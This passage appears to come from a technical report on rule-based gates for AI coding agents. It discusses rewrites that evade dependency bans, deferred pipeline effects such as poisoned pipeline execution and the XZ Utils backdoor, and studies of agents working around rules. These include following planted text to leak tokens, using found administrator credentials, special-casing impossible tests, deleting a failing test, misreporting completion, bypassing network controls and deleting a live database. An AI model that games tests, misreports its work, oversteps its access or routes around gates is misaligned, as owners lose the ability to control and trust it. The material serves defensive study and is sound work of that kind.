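Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well and that there had been no strict separation between people who had read it and people who wrote the new version. But he called such separation "a means to an end, not the end itself", and said the end was code that does not derive from the original. He reported that JPlag measured at most 1.29% similarity between the new release and the previous one, while the similarity between earlier releases was mostly 80% to 93%. He also said he had started in an empty repository without access to the old source code and had told Claude not to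 base anything on LGPL-licensed code.

The other facts don't clearly favour either man. Willison found in the project's published plans that Claude had looked at one file from the old code, a list of character sets, and he thought it very likely that Claude's training data had included chardet. He still leaned towards considering the rewrite legitimate. Corbet (2026) pointed out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation into another programming language would also score low, although most people would say that it derived from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, wrote later in March that he saw no basis for requiring the new release to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified any protected material surviving from the old versions.

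Moumoula and colleagues take no side, but their results weaken the score as evidence. Some of their agents had access to the original and still produced rewrites with very low similarity to it, so a low score does not show that the writer worked without the original. Six of the rewrites scored below 5%, though none scored quite as low as 1.29%. The researchers recommend checking records of the work, such as the instructions, the logs and the files available to the agent, and asking how many attempts came before the published one.

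A licence check at the payments company would not detect any of this. It would find that chardet 7.0.0 is labelled MIT and accept the package. That may be the right result, but it would depend on a label that the library's original author disputes.

### What a dependency ban is for

Suppose the payments company refuses `sheetwriter`, and an agent that knows this writes its own spreadsheet code. The company may be pleased or alarmed, depending on why it refused the library, but a rule that contains only the library's name does not record that reason.

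| Reason for the ban | If the repository contains an exact copy | If the repository contains a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not trust the supplier | New releases stop arriving, but the supplier's code still runs | The supplier's code no longer runs, though its design may survive |
| The library has a known flaw | The flaw remains | The flaw may disappear, unless the rewrite reproduces it |
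| The licence has unwanted conditions | The conditions still apply | People may disagree about whether they apply, as with chardet |
| The library makes network calls | The calls continue | The calls continue if the rewrite includes them |

Rewriting code satisfies a ban aimed at a supplier more easily than it satisfies any other ban. If the company worries that someone might take over the supplier's account and publish a malicious release, an agent can remove that risk by writing the code inside the repository. The company's own staff then have to maintain that code.

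Whether a known flaw remains after a rewrite depends on the kind of flaw. A slip, such as a missing check on the length of a file, may not reappear, but a design mistake, such as a weak method of encrypting spreadsheets, will return if the new code has to produce files that work with the old ones. The company would also stop receiving warnings about the flaw, as it would with any undeclared copy.

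`sheetwriter` was banned because its error reports can send customers' names to its developers. An agent asked to reproduce the library faithfully could include these reports as one more feature. Python's standard library can send web requests, so the new code would need no entry in the manifest. It would pass both the approved-list rule and the import ban, and the names would leave the company just as they did with the original.

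An agent asked only for a spreadsheet would probably write a short function that saves the report and sends nothing. The owners want this function, but it may resemble parts of `sheetwriter` because both have to produce the same file format. A hard rule against code similar to the library might block this safe replacement, while the tested detectors would miss many thorough rewrites of the library that still send error reports.

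The owners can avoid some of this confusion by writing down the purpose of each ban and choosing a check that fits it. For an untrusted supplier, the gate can compare package names and file hashes with those of the supplier's releases. For a known flaw, the owners can run a test that will catch it in the original, a copy or a rewrite if the test uses the right input. For a licence, the company can require a record of how the agent produced the code and ask a lawyer about doubtful cases.

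A rule meant to restrict a capability should name that capability, as in "the program that produces reports may open network connections only to the company's own mail server." A gate could enforce part of this rule by refusing networking imports in the report's folder, but a function elsewhere in the repository could still make the connection. A limit on the connections themselves would apply equally to `sheetwriter`, an edited copy and a complete rewrite, because it does not depend on how the code is written.

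## Changes that take effect later

The payments company's four rules apply when an agent proposes a change or a command, whereas a limit on network connections applies while a program runs, which can be months later. A change has a deferred effect when it only stores a file that someone or something runs later. When it runs, the code may have access to data and passwords that the agent never had.

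### From edit to effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make failed tests easier to understand. The agent edits `tests/settings.py` so that a failed test prints the whole record it was checking. The agent tries the change on made-up customer records, and the output is much clearer. But every Sunday the company's build server, which builds and tests the software automatically, runs the same tests on a copy of the real customer database and sends the log to an outside firm for storage.

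| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tuesday morning | The agent changes what a failed test prints |
| Acceptance | Tuesday afternoon | The gate accepts the change, which involves no protected path, binary file, download tool or new package |
| Trigger | Sunday, 2:00 a.m. | A scheduler starts the tests on real data, and one test fails |
| Effect | Sunday, 2:05 a.m. | The build server sends a log containing a customer's record to the outside firm |

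If every test passes that Sunday, no record leaves the company that day. Weeks later, an unrelated change may cause the first test failure and trigger the leak, and whoever investigates will probably start with that unrelated change.

The gate could not have detected this in advance, because the administrators set up the Sunday run on the build server and the repository contains nothing about the real data or the outside firm. The owners had also sensibly limited the agent's own session to made-up customer data, but its code reached the real data because another machine ran it.

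### Who runs a stored file

Several kinds of file commonly wait for someone else to run them.

| Stored file | What runs it | Rights it usually has |
|---|---|---|
| A package's install script | The package installer, on a developer's machine or a build server | Those of the developer or the build job |
| A build file, such as a `Makefile` | The build program | The same, often with passwords for publishing the result |
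| Test configuration | The test program | The same, often with access to a test database |
| A version-control hook | Git, in the course of ordinary commands | Those of the person who runs Git |
| An automated workflow | The hosting service or build server, after an event or at a fixed time | A token for the repository and any secrets that the owners give the job |

Install scripts can run before anyone uses the package. In *npm's defaults are bad*, Nesbitt (2026) criticises the JavaScript installer npm for letting every package, including indirect dependencies, run code during installation. Very few packages need this, and most of those compile C or C++ code for the user's machine. Nesbitt describes an attack on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. The attacker published a release of axios that depended on a new package, whose install script put remote-control malware on the developer's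 machine even if the developer never ran a program that used axios.

Running a script can also trigger an installation. According to *Build Settings*, in the documentation for another installer, pnpm, whenever a developer runs one of a project's scripts, pnpm by default checks whether the installed packages are out of date and, if they are, installs the current ones first. A developer who only wants to run the tests may therefore also install a package that an agent added to the manifest that morning.

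A hook is a script that Git runs at a fixed point in its work, such as just before it saves a commit. Git does not copy hooks when someone clones a repository, but many projects keep shared hooks in an ordinary folder and turn them on with a setup command. Claude Code can normally change to another folder inside the project, or read a repository's state with `git`, without prompting the user. In Manual mode, it prompts when one command does both, because, according to Anthropic's documentation, running `git` in a new folder can execute that folder's hooks. This is still a syntactic rule, since the prompt depends on the change of folder and not on what the hooks contain. But it applies when a stored hook could run, which may be long after someone saved it.

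An automated workflow is a file of commands that a hosting service runs after an event, such as a push or a new pull request. GitHub gives each run a temporary token for the repository, according to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. If the token has write permission, code in the workflow can change the repository or its releases. OWASP advises owners to treat these workflows as critical code, perhaps more critical than the software they build.

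Another agent can also trigger a change's delayed effect. Some packages now include skill files, and since version 12.11 pnpm can link them into the folders where coding agents look for skills, but only after someone approves them. Without that approval, installing a package could change the instructions an agent reads in its next session.

### Scripts that a protected workflow calls

The payments company could add its workflow files to the protected paths. Suppose one of them contains these lines:

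```yaml
steps:
  - run: make test
  - run: python tools/send_log.py
```

An agent that edits the `Makefile` or `tools/send_log.py` changes what the build server does without changing either line in the protected file. The protected file depends on these unprotected files, just as `deploy/settings.py` depended on `common/addresses.py`.

OWASP's 2022 list of the ten main security risks in CI/CD, the automated systems that build, test and release software, includes this problem as "poisoned pipeline execution". A pipeline is the sequence of automated steps. A copy of the list on GitHub, erickrazr's *OWASP Top 10 CICD Security Risks*, describes a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, an attacker edits the workflow file, which owners can prevent by keeping that file on a protected branch or in another repository. These protections don't stop the indirect form, in which the attacker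 edits a file that the workflow uses.

The entry gives four examples of such files: build files for `make`, scripts stored beside the source code, tests, and the configuration of linters and security scanners. Many linters and scanners load extra code from a place named in their configuration, so they can end up running code that nobody has checked.

The attacker's commands run with all the access of the build job, whichever file the attacker edits. According to the entry, that access usually includes valuable credentials and the ability to pass software to later stages as if it were a legitimate build.

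OWASP's list describes attackers, but the edit to `tests/settings.py` follows the same indirect route by accident. The list draws on known breaches and a review of hundreds of CI/CD systems, so the route almost certainly exists in practice. The list doesn't measure how often anyone uses that route. Its two founders worked for its sponsor, Cider Security, a security company with some interest in presenting such risks as serious.

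If the owners protected every file that a workflow uses, they would also block edits to the tests. Coding agents could then no longer write tests, which is one of their most useful jobs, or repair tests that their own changes had broken.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known deferred effect of this kind came from a human contributor to XZ Utils, a set of compression programs with a library that many Linux systems include. The contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, began sending useful changes in 2021 and later became one of the project's maintainers. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that could give its creator control of some Linux servers through their remote-login software.

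Most of the hidden code was in compressed files that the project presented as test data. The files did nothing until someone built the library from the official release, whose build instructions put the files' contents into the finished library. Developers of Linux distributions routinely build such releases, and they triggered this step by doing so. The effect on other people's servers would have come later still, if the attacker had connected to them.

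Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than before. He reported it on 29 March 2024, when the affected versions had mainly reached test and development editions of the distributions.

Here is how rules like those of the payments company would have applied to the test files and the releases.

| Rule | What it would have read | Likely verdict |
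|---|---|---|
| No edits under protected paths | New files in the folder for test data | Accept, since contributors often add files there |
| No binary files | Compressed data that people can't read | Refuse, along with the genuine test files |
| No command that starts a download tool | The usual commands for building the library | Accept |
| No package outside an approved list | No new package in the project, and a newer version of a familiar one for its users | Accept |

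The rule against binary files does best, but a compression project could hardly have adopted it, because its tests need compressed files, including damaged ones, to check how the programs handle them. The maintainers would probably have exempted the test folder, which would also have exempted the code hidden there.

A gate on the repository would also have missed part of the evidence, because one of the altered build instructions was only in the release archives. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the extra file, but projects of this kind normally add generated files to their releases, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. Requiring a maintainer's approval would not have helped either, since Jia Tan was a maintainer.

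The case shows that a stored file can pass as test data until a build uses it for something else. It involved years of deliberate preparation by one or more people, so it is weak evidence of how often coding agents cause delayed effects. Those effects are more likely to resemble the Sunday log.

### One acceptance and many runs

Accepting a change amounts to predicting what the code will do in every later run. That depends on the version of the code, the data it receives, its permissions and the other software on the machine. Only the code is fixed when the change is checked, and only until someone changes it again.

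The harm may not need another code change. Suppose the Sunday tests used made-up customer data, and an administrator switches them to real data in June to find more errors. The log starts to leak although nobody has changed the repository, so the gate has nothing to check.

A sound gate could prevent harm in later runs by considering all the data and permissions the code might ever have. It would then refuse the edit to `tests/settings.py`, because the edit could print a customer's record on a machine where that does harm. It would refuse most debugging output for the same reason. Owners who want useful debugging output also have to control the later runs, because checking a change once, when it arrives, is only a proxy for that control.

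A stored file can do damage in a pipeline only if several conditions hold, and owners can remove some of them after the file is accepted. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?*, a successful attack requires, among other things, that the change starts the pipeline without further approval and that the build machine can reach secrets or other non-public resources.

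### Install scripts off by default

Package installers have changed the most. In July 2026, npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also stopped fetching packages from Git repositories and other web addresses by default. GitHub's earlier announcement, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), explains that the block on scripts also covers packages that have no install script but include instructions for compiling native code, because npm would otherwise compile them automatically.

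pnpm made the same change to install scripts in January 2025, about 18 months earlier, according to Robert, who writes a technical blog. Its current default is stricter than npm's. npm skips unapproved scripts and lists them at the end of the installation, while pnpm makes the installation fail. An agent or a build server could easily overlook npm's list, but a failed installation is harder to ignore.

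Approvals can be narrow or broad. By default, npm records the exact version that someone reviewed, so a new version needs a new approval. Owners can also approve a package by name, which saves work but covers versions that nobody has reviewed. For a package from a Git repository, pnpm requires the owner to specify either the repository or one exact commit, and doesn't accept the package name alone. If a local patch gives a package an install script, pnpm requires approval for that script too.

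These defaults mainly slow work down. Projects with native code may fail on the build server until someone approves the relevant packages, and approving exact versions adds a small review to every update. An agent faced with a failed installation may try to add the approval itself. Both installers can store approvals in a project file, so the company would need a path rule for that file or require an owner to approve changes to it.

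Turning off install scripts blocks only one way for a package's code to run. The project's own scripts still run, as Robert points out, and so does a package's ordinary code once a program uses it. `sheetwriter` would still send its error reports when the nightly report failed to format a cell. Some code can also run during installation with scripts off. pnpm's setting for turning them off still lets a project's pnpm configuration file execute code. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that packages from Git repositories could cause code to run in npm even with scripts off. This is one reason npm 12 refuses such packages by default. In a discussion of install scripts on GitHub, a developer conceded that blocking them "only makes one attack vector harder", but thought this worthwhile.

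pnpm also delays new releases. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, explains that the installer now ignores any version less than a day old unless the owner changes the setting. The delay gives other people time to discover a malicious release, so it works only if someone is looking. It could also hold up an urgent security repair, and pnpm's repair command therefore adds the corrected versions to a list of exceptions. According to Robert, npm has offered a similar delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

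### Approval before a workflow runs

A person can also decide whether a workflow should run on a proposed change. For public repositories, OWASP recommends requiring approval before an outside contributor's pull request can start a workflow. GitHub also offers a weaker setting that requires approval only for first-time contributors. OWASP warns against this setting because someone could first submit a harmless spelling fix, and workflows would then run on their later changes without approval.

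This setting may not cover a company's coding agents. It applies to people who don't belong to the repository or organisation, but an agent often works through an employee's account or one the company created for it. The payments company would have to check how GitHub classifies its agents' accounts, or add its own approval step.

Code can also change between approval and execution. If a colleague approves a pull request and the agent adds another commit before the workflow starts, the workflow may run code that the colleague never saw. OWASP recommends tying the approval to one commit and running only that version.

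Such precise approvals take a lot of colleagues' time when agents write the changes, because agents learn from test results and may submit many versions of a change. If agents opened 40 pull requests a day with five commits each, colleagues would have to approve 200 runs a day. They would probably stop reading each request carefully, as users of Claude Code often do with permission prompts. The company could require approval only for workflows that use real data or secrets and let the rest run without it.

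### Builds with few rights and no secrets

For the remaining workflows, the company can limit what the code is able to do. OWASP's list recommends running unreviewed code on isolated machines without secrets and giving each pipeline only the credentials it needs. The cheat sheet adds that the repository token should be read-only by default and that owners should restrict which outside addresses a build machine can contact.

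Using made-up records in the tests would have helped with the Sunday log, because a failed test could print all of them without any customer's data leaving the company. The company would not have to predict which edit might cause a leak. But realistic test data takes work to create, and some errors appear only with the odd names and incomplete addresses that real customers supply.

Some jobs cannot work without secrets. A release job needs permission to publish the software, and a test of the connection to a bank may need a password for the bank's test system. Following OWASP's advice means running untrusted code in one job and keeping credentials in another. The company then has more pipelines to maintain, and a developer may discover a problem with the bank connection only after the change is in the main code.

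Separate jobs can still be unsafe if they share files carelessly. Build servers often keep a cache of files from earlier runs so that they don't have to download or compile everything again. OWASP warns that an unprivileged run can leave a harmful file in the cache, and a release job with broader permissions can use it later. This deferred effect occurs inside the build system, and a gate on the repository would not examine the file. OWASP advises turning off caches for releases, which makes those builds slower.

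### Checking again at the trigger

A check made just before a change takes effect can use information that did not exist when the gate accepted the change. Before the Sunday run, the build server could list the commits since the last approved run and stop if any of them changed the tests or their configuration. A colleague who knows that the run uses real data and an outside log service could then review those few edits.

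GitHub lets owners name the people who must approve a workflow before it deploys software to a particular system, and OWASP recommends this for critical systems. GitHub is also planning a similar check for npm, its package registry, where some access tokens currently let a program publish a package without a second proof of identity. From about January 2027, GitHub expects to limit these tokens to preparing a release, which will become public only after a person approves it with that second proof.

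The burden of requiring approval depends on how often the trigger occurs. A release every two weeks leaves time for someone to review it, but a Sunday run at 2 a.m. would have to wait until Monday unless someone was on call. Nobody could approve each of the payment service's thousands of daily requests, even though each one runs code that agents have changed.

A check at the trigger also comes before the effect. The colleague sees the current code, data and rights, but still has to predict what the program will do with them, and might overlook the new line in `tests/settings.py`. A sandbox can stop the build server from connecting to the outside firm. The record would then stay inside the company even if the colleague missed the line, but the firm would no longer receive any logs.

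## What agents do when a rule stands in their way

In the earlier examples from the payments company, each agent did what someone had asked without resisting a rule, and the gate did not check what turned out to matter. A rule can also block the obvious way to finish a task. The agent may then stop and report the problem, repeat the refused request, or look for another way that the gate permits. Researchers have begun to measure these reactions, mostly in small experiments with invented services and faulty tests.

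### Requests that a gate refused

Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code for his experiment before running it. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked in small repositories that each contained one of four temptations, with five repositories per temptation. Every agent worked in each repository once without a rules file, once with one, and once with a neutral file of about the same length. This gave 15 runs for each temptation in each condition.

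Three of the temptations involved requests to a mock service. The gate was in front of this service in the first two conditions and absent in the third.

| Temptation | Runs with an attempt behind the gate | Runs without a gate in which the same request reached the service |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses a request, and the documentation mentions an older route marked "do not use" | 1 of 30 | 1 of 15 |
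| The agent's access token does not work, but a stronger token and a destructive function are within reach | 1 of 30 | 3 of 15, all refused by the service itself |
| Text that the agent reads tells it to send its token to another address | 3 of 30 | 3 of 15 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests to do so. All five were among OpenCode's 30 runs. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their combined 60 runs, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The overall rate of 5.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any one of the three agents.

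One OpenCode run sent seven of the 11 blocked requests while trying to use the destructive function. One of the seven carried an administrator's token that the agent had found in a backup file, although the repository's rules file told it never to use a credential it had not been given for the task. The rules file may still have had some effect. OpenCode's requests with a found token reached the service in all five runs without the file and in none with it, but five runs are too few to be sure.

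When the service refused the request the task needed, the agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs.

The fourth temptation was a file recommending an invented package for work that Python's standard library could do. No condition had a gate for this. Agents added the package in none of the 15 runs without a rules file, none of the 15 with one, and one of the 15 with the neutral file. A count of 0 in 15 is consistent with a true rate of up to 20%. It also understates the agents' willingness, because agents in three other runs tried to install the package and failed, and at least two of those runs were in the conditions with a count of zero.

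Dhuri reports several serious flaws. Each combination of agent, repository and condition ran only once. A script error applied the gate to every run in two conditions at three of the boundaries, so nobody knows how often those agents would have succeeded without it. Dhuri also switched off the vendors' permission prompts, which might have stopped some attempts in ordinary use. In one of the five repositories with planted text, the gate removed the text before the agent could read it. The study had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for any verdict on the boundaries, but it had only 15, so it reached no verdict.

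### Restrictions that nobody announced

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied obstacles on a larger scale in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full control of its machine and an open network connection. At the strictest, it could write to only a few folders, had no administrator rights and could reach only approved internet addresses. The researchers graded task success and cost but not obedience, because nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, which showed up only as ordinary error messages.

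The researchers confirmed that 82 of the tasks could still be solved at the strictest level. Success on these tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up, and the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

To see what the agents were doing, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one model on two tasks. The median cost had roughly tripled, and they attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds. For example, agents built a tool from source code when they could not install it, or found substitute data.

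Nobody had forbidden these workarounds, and a user might welcome them. But at the payments company, an equally persistent agent that was refused a package could copy the package's code into the codebase without declaring it, and the approved-list rule cannot detect such a copy.

The list of approved addresses also stopped little of the agents' work. The official solutions needed files from 30 internet domains, 21 of which were not on the list. But the network limit alone made only one task impossible, because every other blocked file had an equivalent at an approved address. This helps owners who want work to continue, but the list would not have worked for owners who wanted to keep out a particular tool.

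In a related problem, five of the benchmark's own checks required an incidental detail, such as one exact installation folder for a tool. On one task, the check rejected correct work because it was in a different folder. When the researchers also accepted the folder where agents were allowed to write, the measured success rate on that task rose from 0% to 80.6%.

These results come from one benchmark, and the study cannot show how the agents would have behaved if someone had explained the restrictions. An agent that sees "connection refused" may reasonably treat it as a technical fault.

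### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Faulty tests allow a cleaner measurement because they can make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

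Suppose a test for the payments company's `total` function wrongly expects 360 for payments of 100 and 250. An agent could change the test, or it could write this:

```python
def total(payments):
    if payments == [100, 250]:
        return 360
    return sum(payments)
```

Programmers call this special-casing. *EPISTEME* (2026), which proposes a system for monitoring coding agents, classifies the first option as tampering with the test and the second as exploiting it. A path rule that protects the tests would block the first but allow the second, because the second edits only ordinary source code.

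When one test was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real projects with many files and 2.9% of single-function tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented tampering but did not stop agents from special-casing. It helped most with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. Hiding the tests reduced the passes to almost none, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks.

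The wording of the instructions mattered too. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions on single-function tasks with contradictory tests, all of which forbade changing the tests. GPT-5's pass rate was as high as 92% with looser wording and 1% with the strictest, which also required it to stop if a test was flawed and forbade tailoring code to the tests. OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The looser instructions had a gap much like that of the path rule, since they forbade getting a false pass by changing the tests but did not mention getting one by tailoring the code.

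Those models are now old. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the single-function tasks with newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. All these passes came from special-casing. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, of 60 |
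|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record and look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet did about as well as before on the unaltered tasks, passing 28 or 29 of 30 under every wording. The most effective sentence named the unwanted behaviour, which a path rule cannot do. But *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, reports that agents broke stated prohibitions and limits in 20.8% of 8,443 instances.

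Agents also behave better when they have an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help. On the real projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Ghosh found a similar effect in a small trial with Qwen3.5-4B, a model that runs on an ordinary computer. When the instructions banned edits to the tests and invited the model to report tests that could not pass, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the invitation, it claimed to have finished in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem in its reports.

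In Ghosh's study, 16 of the 55 special cases that agents wrote for tests were in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any test. The number of failed test runs did not help to predict which agents would special-case tests. Zhong and colleagues did find a small effect of repeated attempts, with the average rate rising from 33% to 38% when agents were allowed several submissions.

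In 52 runs, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their special cases unprompted. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and why, all 55 reports named the special case. Asking takes little effort, but the owners of a real repository would have to ask after every task and could not assume that every model would answer so openly. Fixed rules that searched Ghosh's records for signs of cheating caught only 27 of the 55, mostly because a special case need not contain the exact values from the test. A language model that read the same records caught all 55, though such reviewers make mistakes on less obvious changes.

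Neither study shows how often agents do this in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. Ghosh tested one company's models on single functions and measured the effect of the added sentences only on Sonnet.

### A deleted test and a count

An agent could also make the tests pass by removing the one that fails. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) present a gate that checks for this. They tried it on 12 scenarios in a small Python project. Scripts played both the agent and the reviewer, so no language model took part. The gate accepted the three honest scenarios and refused the nine dishonest ones.

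In one of the nine, the script breaks the code and substitutes a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault. It then runs the remaining tests, which pass, and the scripted reviewer accepts the result without examining it. The gate still blocks the change, because fewer tests ran than in the earlier accepted result and no person had approved the reduction.

This syntactic rule only compares two numbers, so it does not depend on an attentive reviewer. It would also block the good-faith removal of an outdated test until a person approved it. The rule uses only the number of tests that ran, not what they check, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording each test's identity as a next step.

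Their gate also ties each test result to a hash of the tested code and everything that code imports, so the result expires when any of it changes and the tests must be run again. When the researchers simulated edits to four randomly chosen parts of five public repositories, a gate that checked only the tested part for changes would have missed 23% to 68% of the expired results. At the payments company, the faulty edit to `common/addresses.py` would have made the old test results for `deploy/settings.py` expire. A new run would have revealed the mistake if one of the tests checked the archive's address.

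Tiwari and colleagues designed both the tricks and the checks that caught them, and recommend independent testing. The reviewer that accepted the deleted test was a script, so the result does not show how often a person would accept one.

### Accident, obstacle and hostile instruction

Permitted edits can lead to a forbidden effect for at least three reasons, and the finished change may look the same in each case.

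| Cause | Example at the payments company | Comparison that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An agent tidies up two functions and sends the customer archive to the wrong firm | The effect is just as common when no rule blocks the task |
| Pursuit of the task around an obstacle | An agent may not add a new provider's address under `deploy/`, so it stores the address elsewhere, and customer records go to a firm that no administrator has checked | The effect is more common when the rule is in force |
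| Hostile instruction | Text in an outside package's documentation tells the agent to add a recipient to the nightly report | The effect disappears when researchers remove the text |

The experiments with impossible tests best isolate the second cause, because they contain no hostile text and an agent is unlikely to accidentally write code that returns the wrong answer for exactly the input in the test.

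Dhuri's experiment separates the second cause from the third, because each repository contained either an obstacle or a planted recommendation. Of the five blocked attempts, two tried to get around an obstacle and three followed planted text. The two causes are not always easy to separate. In one run without a gate, OpenCode noted in its final message that following the planted text would send its token to an additional address, and explained that it had complied because the address belonged to the local service.

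Another part of the same study gives the clearest controlled evidence of an accident. Four agents, including Gemini CLI, worked on ordinary programming tasks, which Dhuri scored with tests the agents could not see. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of these tests without a rules file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. One rule required a key on any request that might be repeated, so that the service could recognise duplicates. Codex also required keys where the task had not asked for them, and the hidden tests failed because they sent none.

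Codex was not trying to evade the rule, and Dhuri considers its strict reading defensible. The other three agents lost less than 2.5 percentage points under the same file. Still, in 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete when its own tests passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

The other two experiments cannot separate the causes, because the agents in *Permission Denied* worked around limits that nobody had described as rules, and Assay's scripts ran as written.

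The owners need to know the cause to choose a remedy. If an agent is only trying to finish its task, a refusal that includes instructions for asking an administrator may be enough. It would do little to stop an agent that has read text instructing it to leak data, and it would not help with mistakes that never trigger a refusal.

### Failures in everyday use

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from user complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 public problem reports from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures, rating 326 of them high or critical. Of the 547 failures, 170 involved data loss and 101 involved a security breach. All 547 arose in ordinary work, without an attacker, and over 65% involved fixing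 bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

In one report, a developer told Claude Code, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added code that used a new package, which the instruction allowed. The package did not work on the company's servers, and the production system crashed. A gate that enforced the developer's rule exactly would have blocked the configuration change but allowed the code that crashed production.

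In another case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for some development data. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated services that already existed. The developer found out six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

Public reports often leave out what the user asked for, so Al Hasan and Biswas do not try to infer the cause of a failure from the request. Their collection therefore cannot show how many failures were accidents and how many came from an agent working around an obstacle.

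In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the chat logs of 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, and the most common complaint, in 38.3% of them, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In 10.2%, it had gone beyond what the developer asked for. Most episodes wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust, and fewer than 10% caused more serious damage. The researchers also used the model to label causes, but its labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a sample of 100 episodes.

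In a few incidents, the rules prohibited more than the technical controls blocked. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which collects known attacks on tests of coding agents, reports that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network controls while searching for material related to their task. It also reports that a model copied the official solutions from a project's saved history.

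The network controls presumably reflected a broader rule that the agents should work without outside help. The agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks, but a one-sentence account is weak evidence of why they acted as they did.

None of these sources gives the rate at which agents cause harm. Nobody files a report about a session in which nothing went wrong, so the total number of sessions behind the 547 failures is unknown. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), another study of public issues and pull requests, warns that its counts show which failures are visible, not how often they happen. Tang and colleagues know how many sessions they searched, but the developers in their sample had chosen to publish or share their logs, so those sessions may not be typical.

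The reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues could not count failures that developers corrected without complaining to the agent. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a maintainer's study of his own repository, omits minor mistakes that he corrected in chat and never recorded. The leak in the nightly report could go on for months without appearing in any such collection, because the report would arrive on time and look correct.

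### Low rates and serious incidents

Dhuri's agents rarely tried to cross a boundary, while Al Hasan and Biswas describe hundreds of severe failures. These findings can both be right if crossings are rare but agents do many tasks. Suppose an agent crosses a boundary in one task out of 1,000. An experiment with 15 runs would have a 98.5% chance of showing no crossings, and one with 90 runs would have a 91% chance. If developers gave such agents 100,000 tasks a day, the agents would cross a boundary about 100 times a day. If one crossing in 100 did serious damage, there would be about one serious incident a day.

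The number of incidents also depends on how often agents meet a rule that matters. In *Harness-IF*, agents failed to do something required in 23.8% of instances and did something forbidden in 20.8%. Although these rates are similar, omissions accounted for 77% of all failures because the test contained over three times as many requirements as prohibitions.

Some experiments overstate how often agents meet these obstacles, and others understate it. Zhong and colleagues put a faulty test in every impossible task, which makes special-casing look more common than it would be in everyday work. Dhuri limited each step to 15 minutes in a tiny repository, but an agent that works for hours in a large one may meet many refusals.

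The damage depends on what the agent can reach. In Dhuri's experiment, the worst possible outcome was an unwanted request to a mock service. The same persistence does far more harm when the agent has access to a live database. Reports of severe damage are therefore good evidence that agents have had access to things they could damage, and weaker evidence that they often try to cross boundaries.

The payments company can estimate how often its agents will work around the gate. Suppose they complete 500 tasks a week, and 20 of these need a change under `deploy/`. If an agent puts the setting somewhere else in 5% of those cases, this will happen about once a week. A trial of 15 such tasks would have a 46% chance of including no such case, so the company could easily conclude that its agents always stop when the gate blocks a change.

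The gate's log is a better source, because it records each refusal and keeps growing. A colleague could look at what the agent did after each refused edit under `deploy/`, since an address it could not add there may turn up in the next file it changed. This check would miss accidents, which trigger no refusal, and any agent that had read the rule beforehand and put the setting elsewhere from the start.

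## Checking the effect instead of the text

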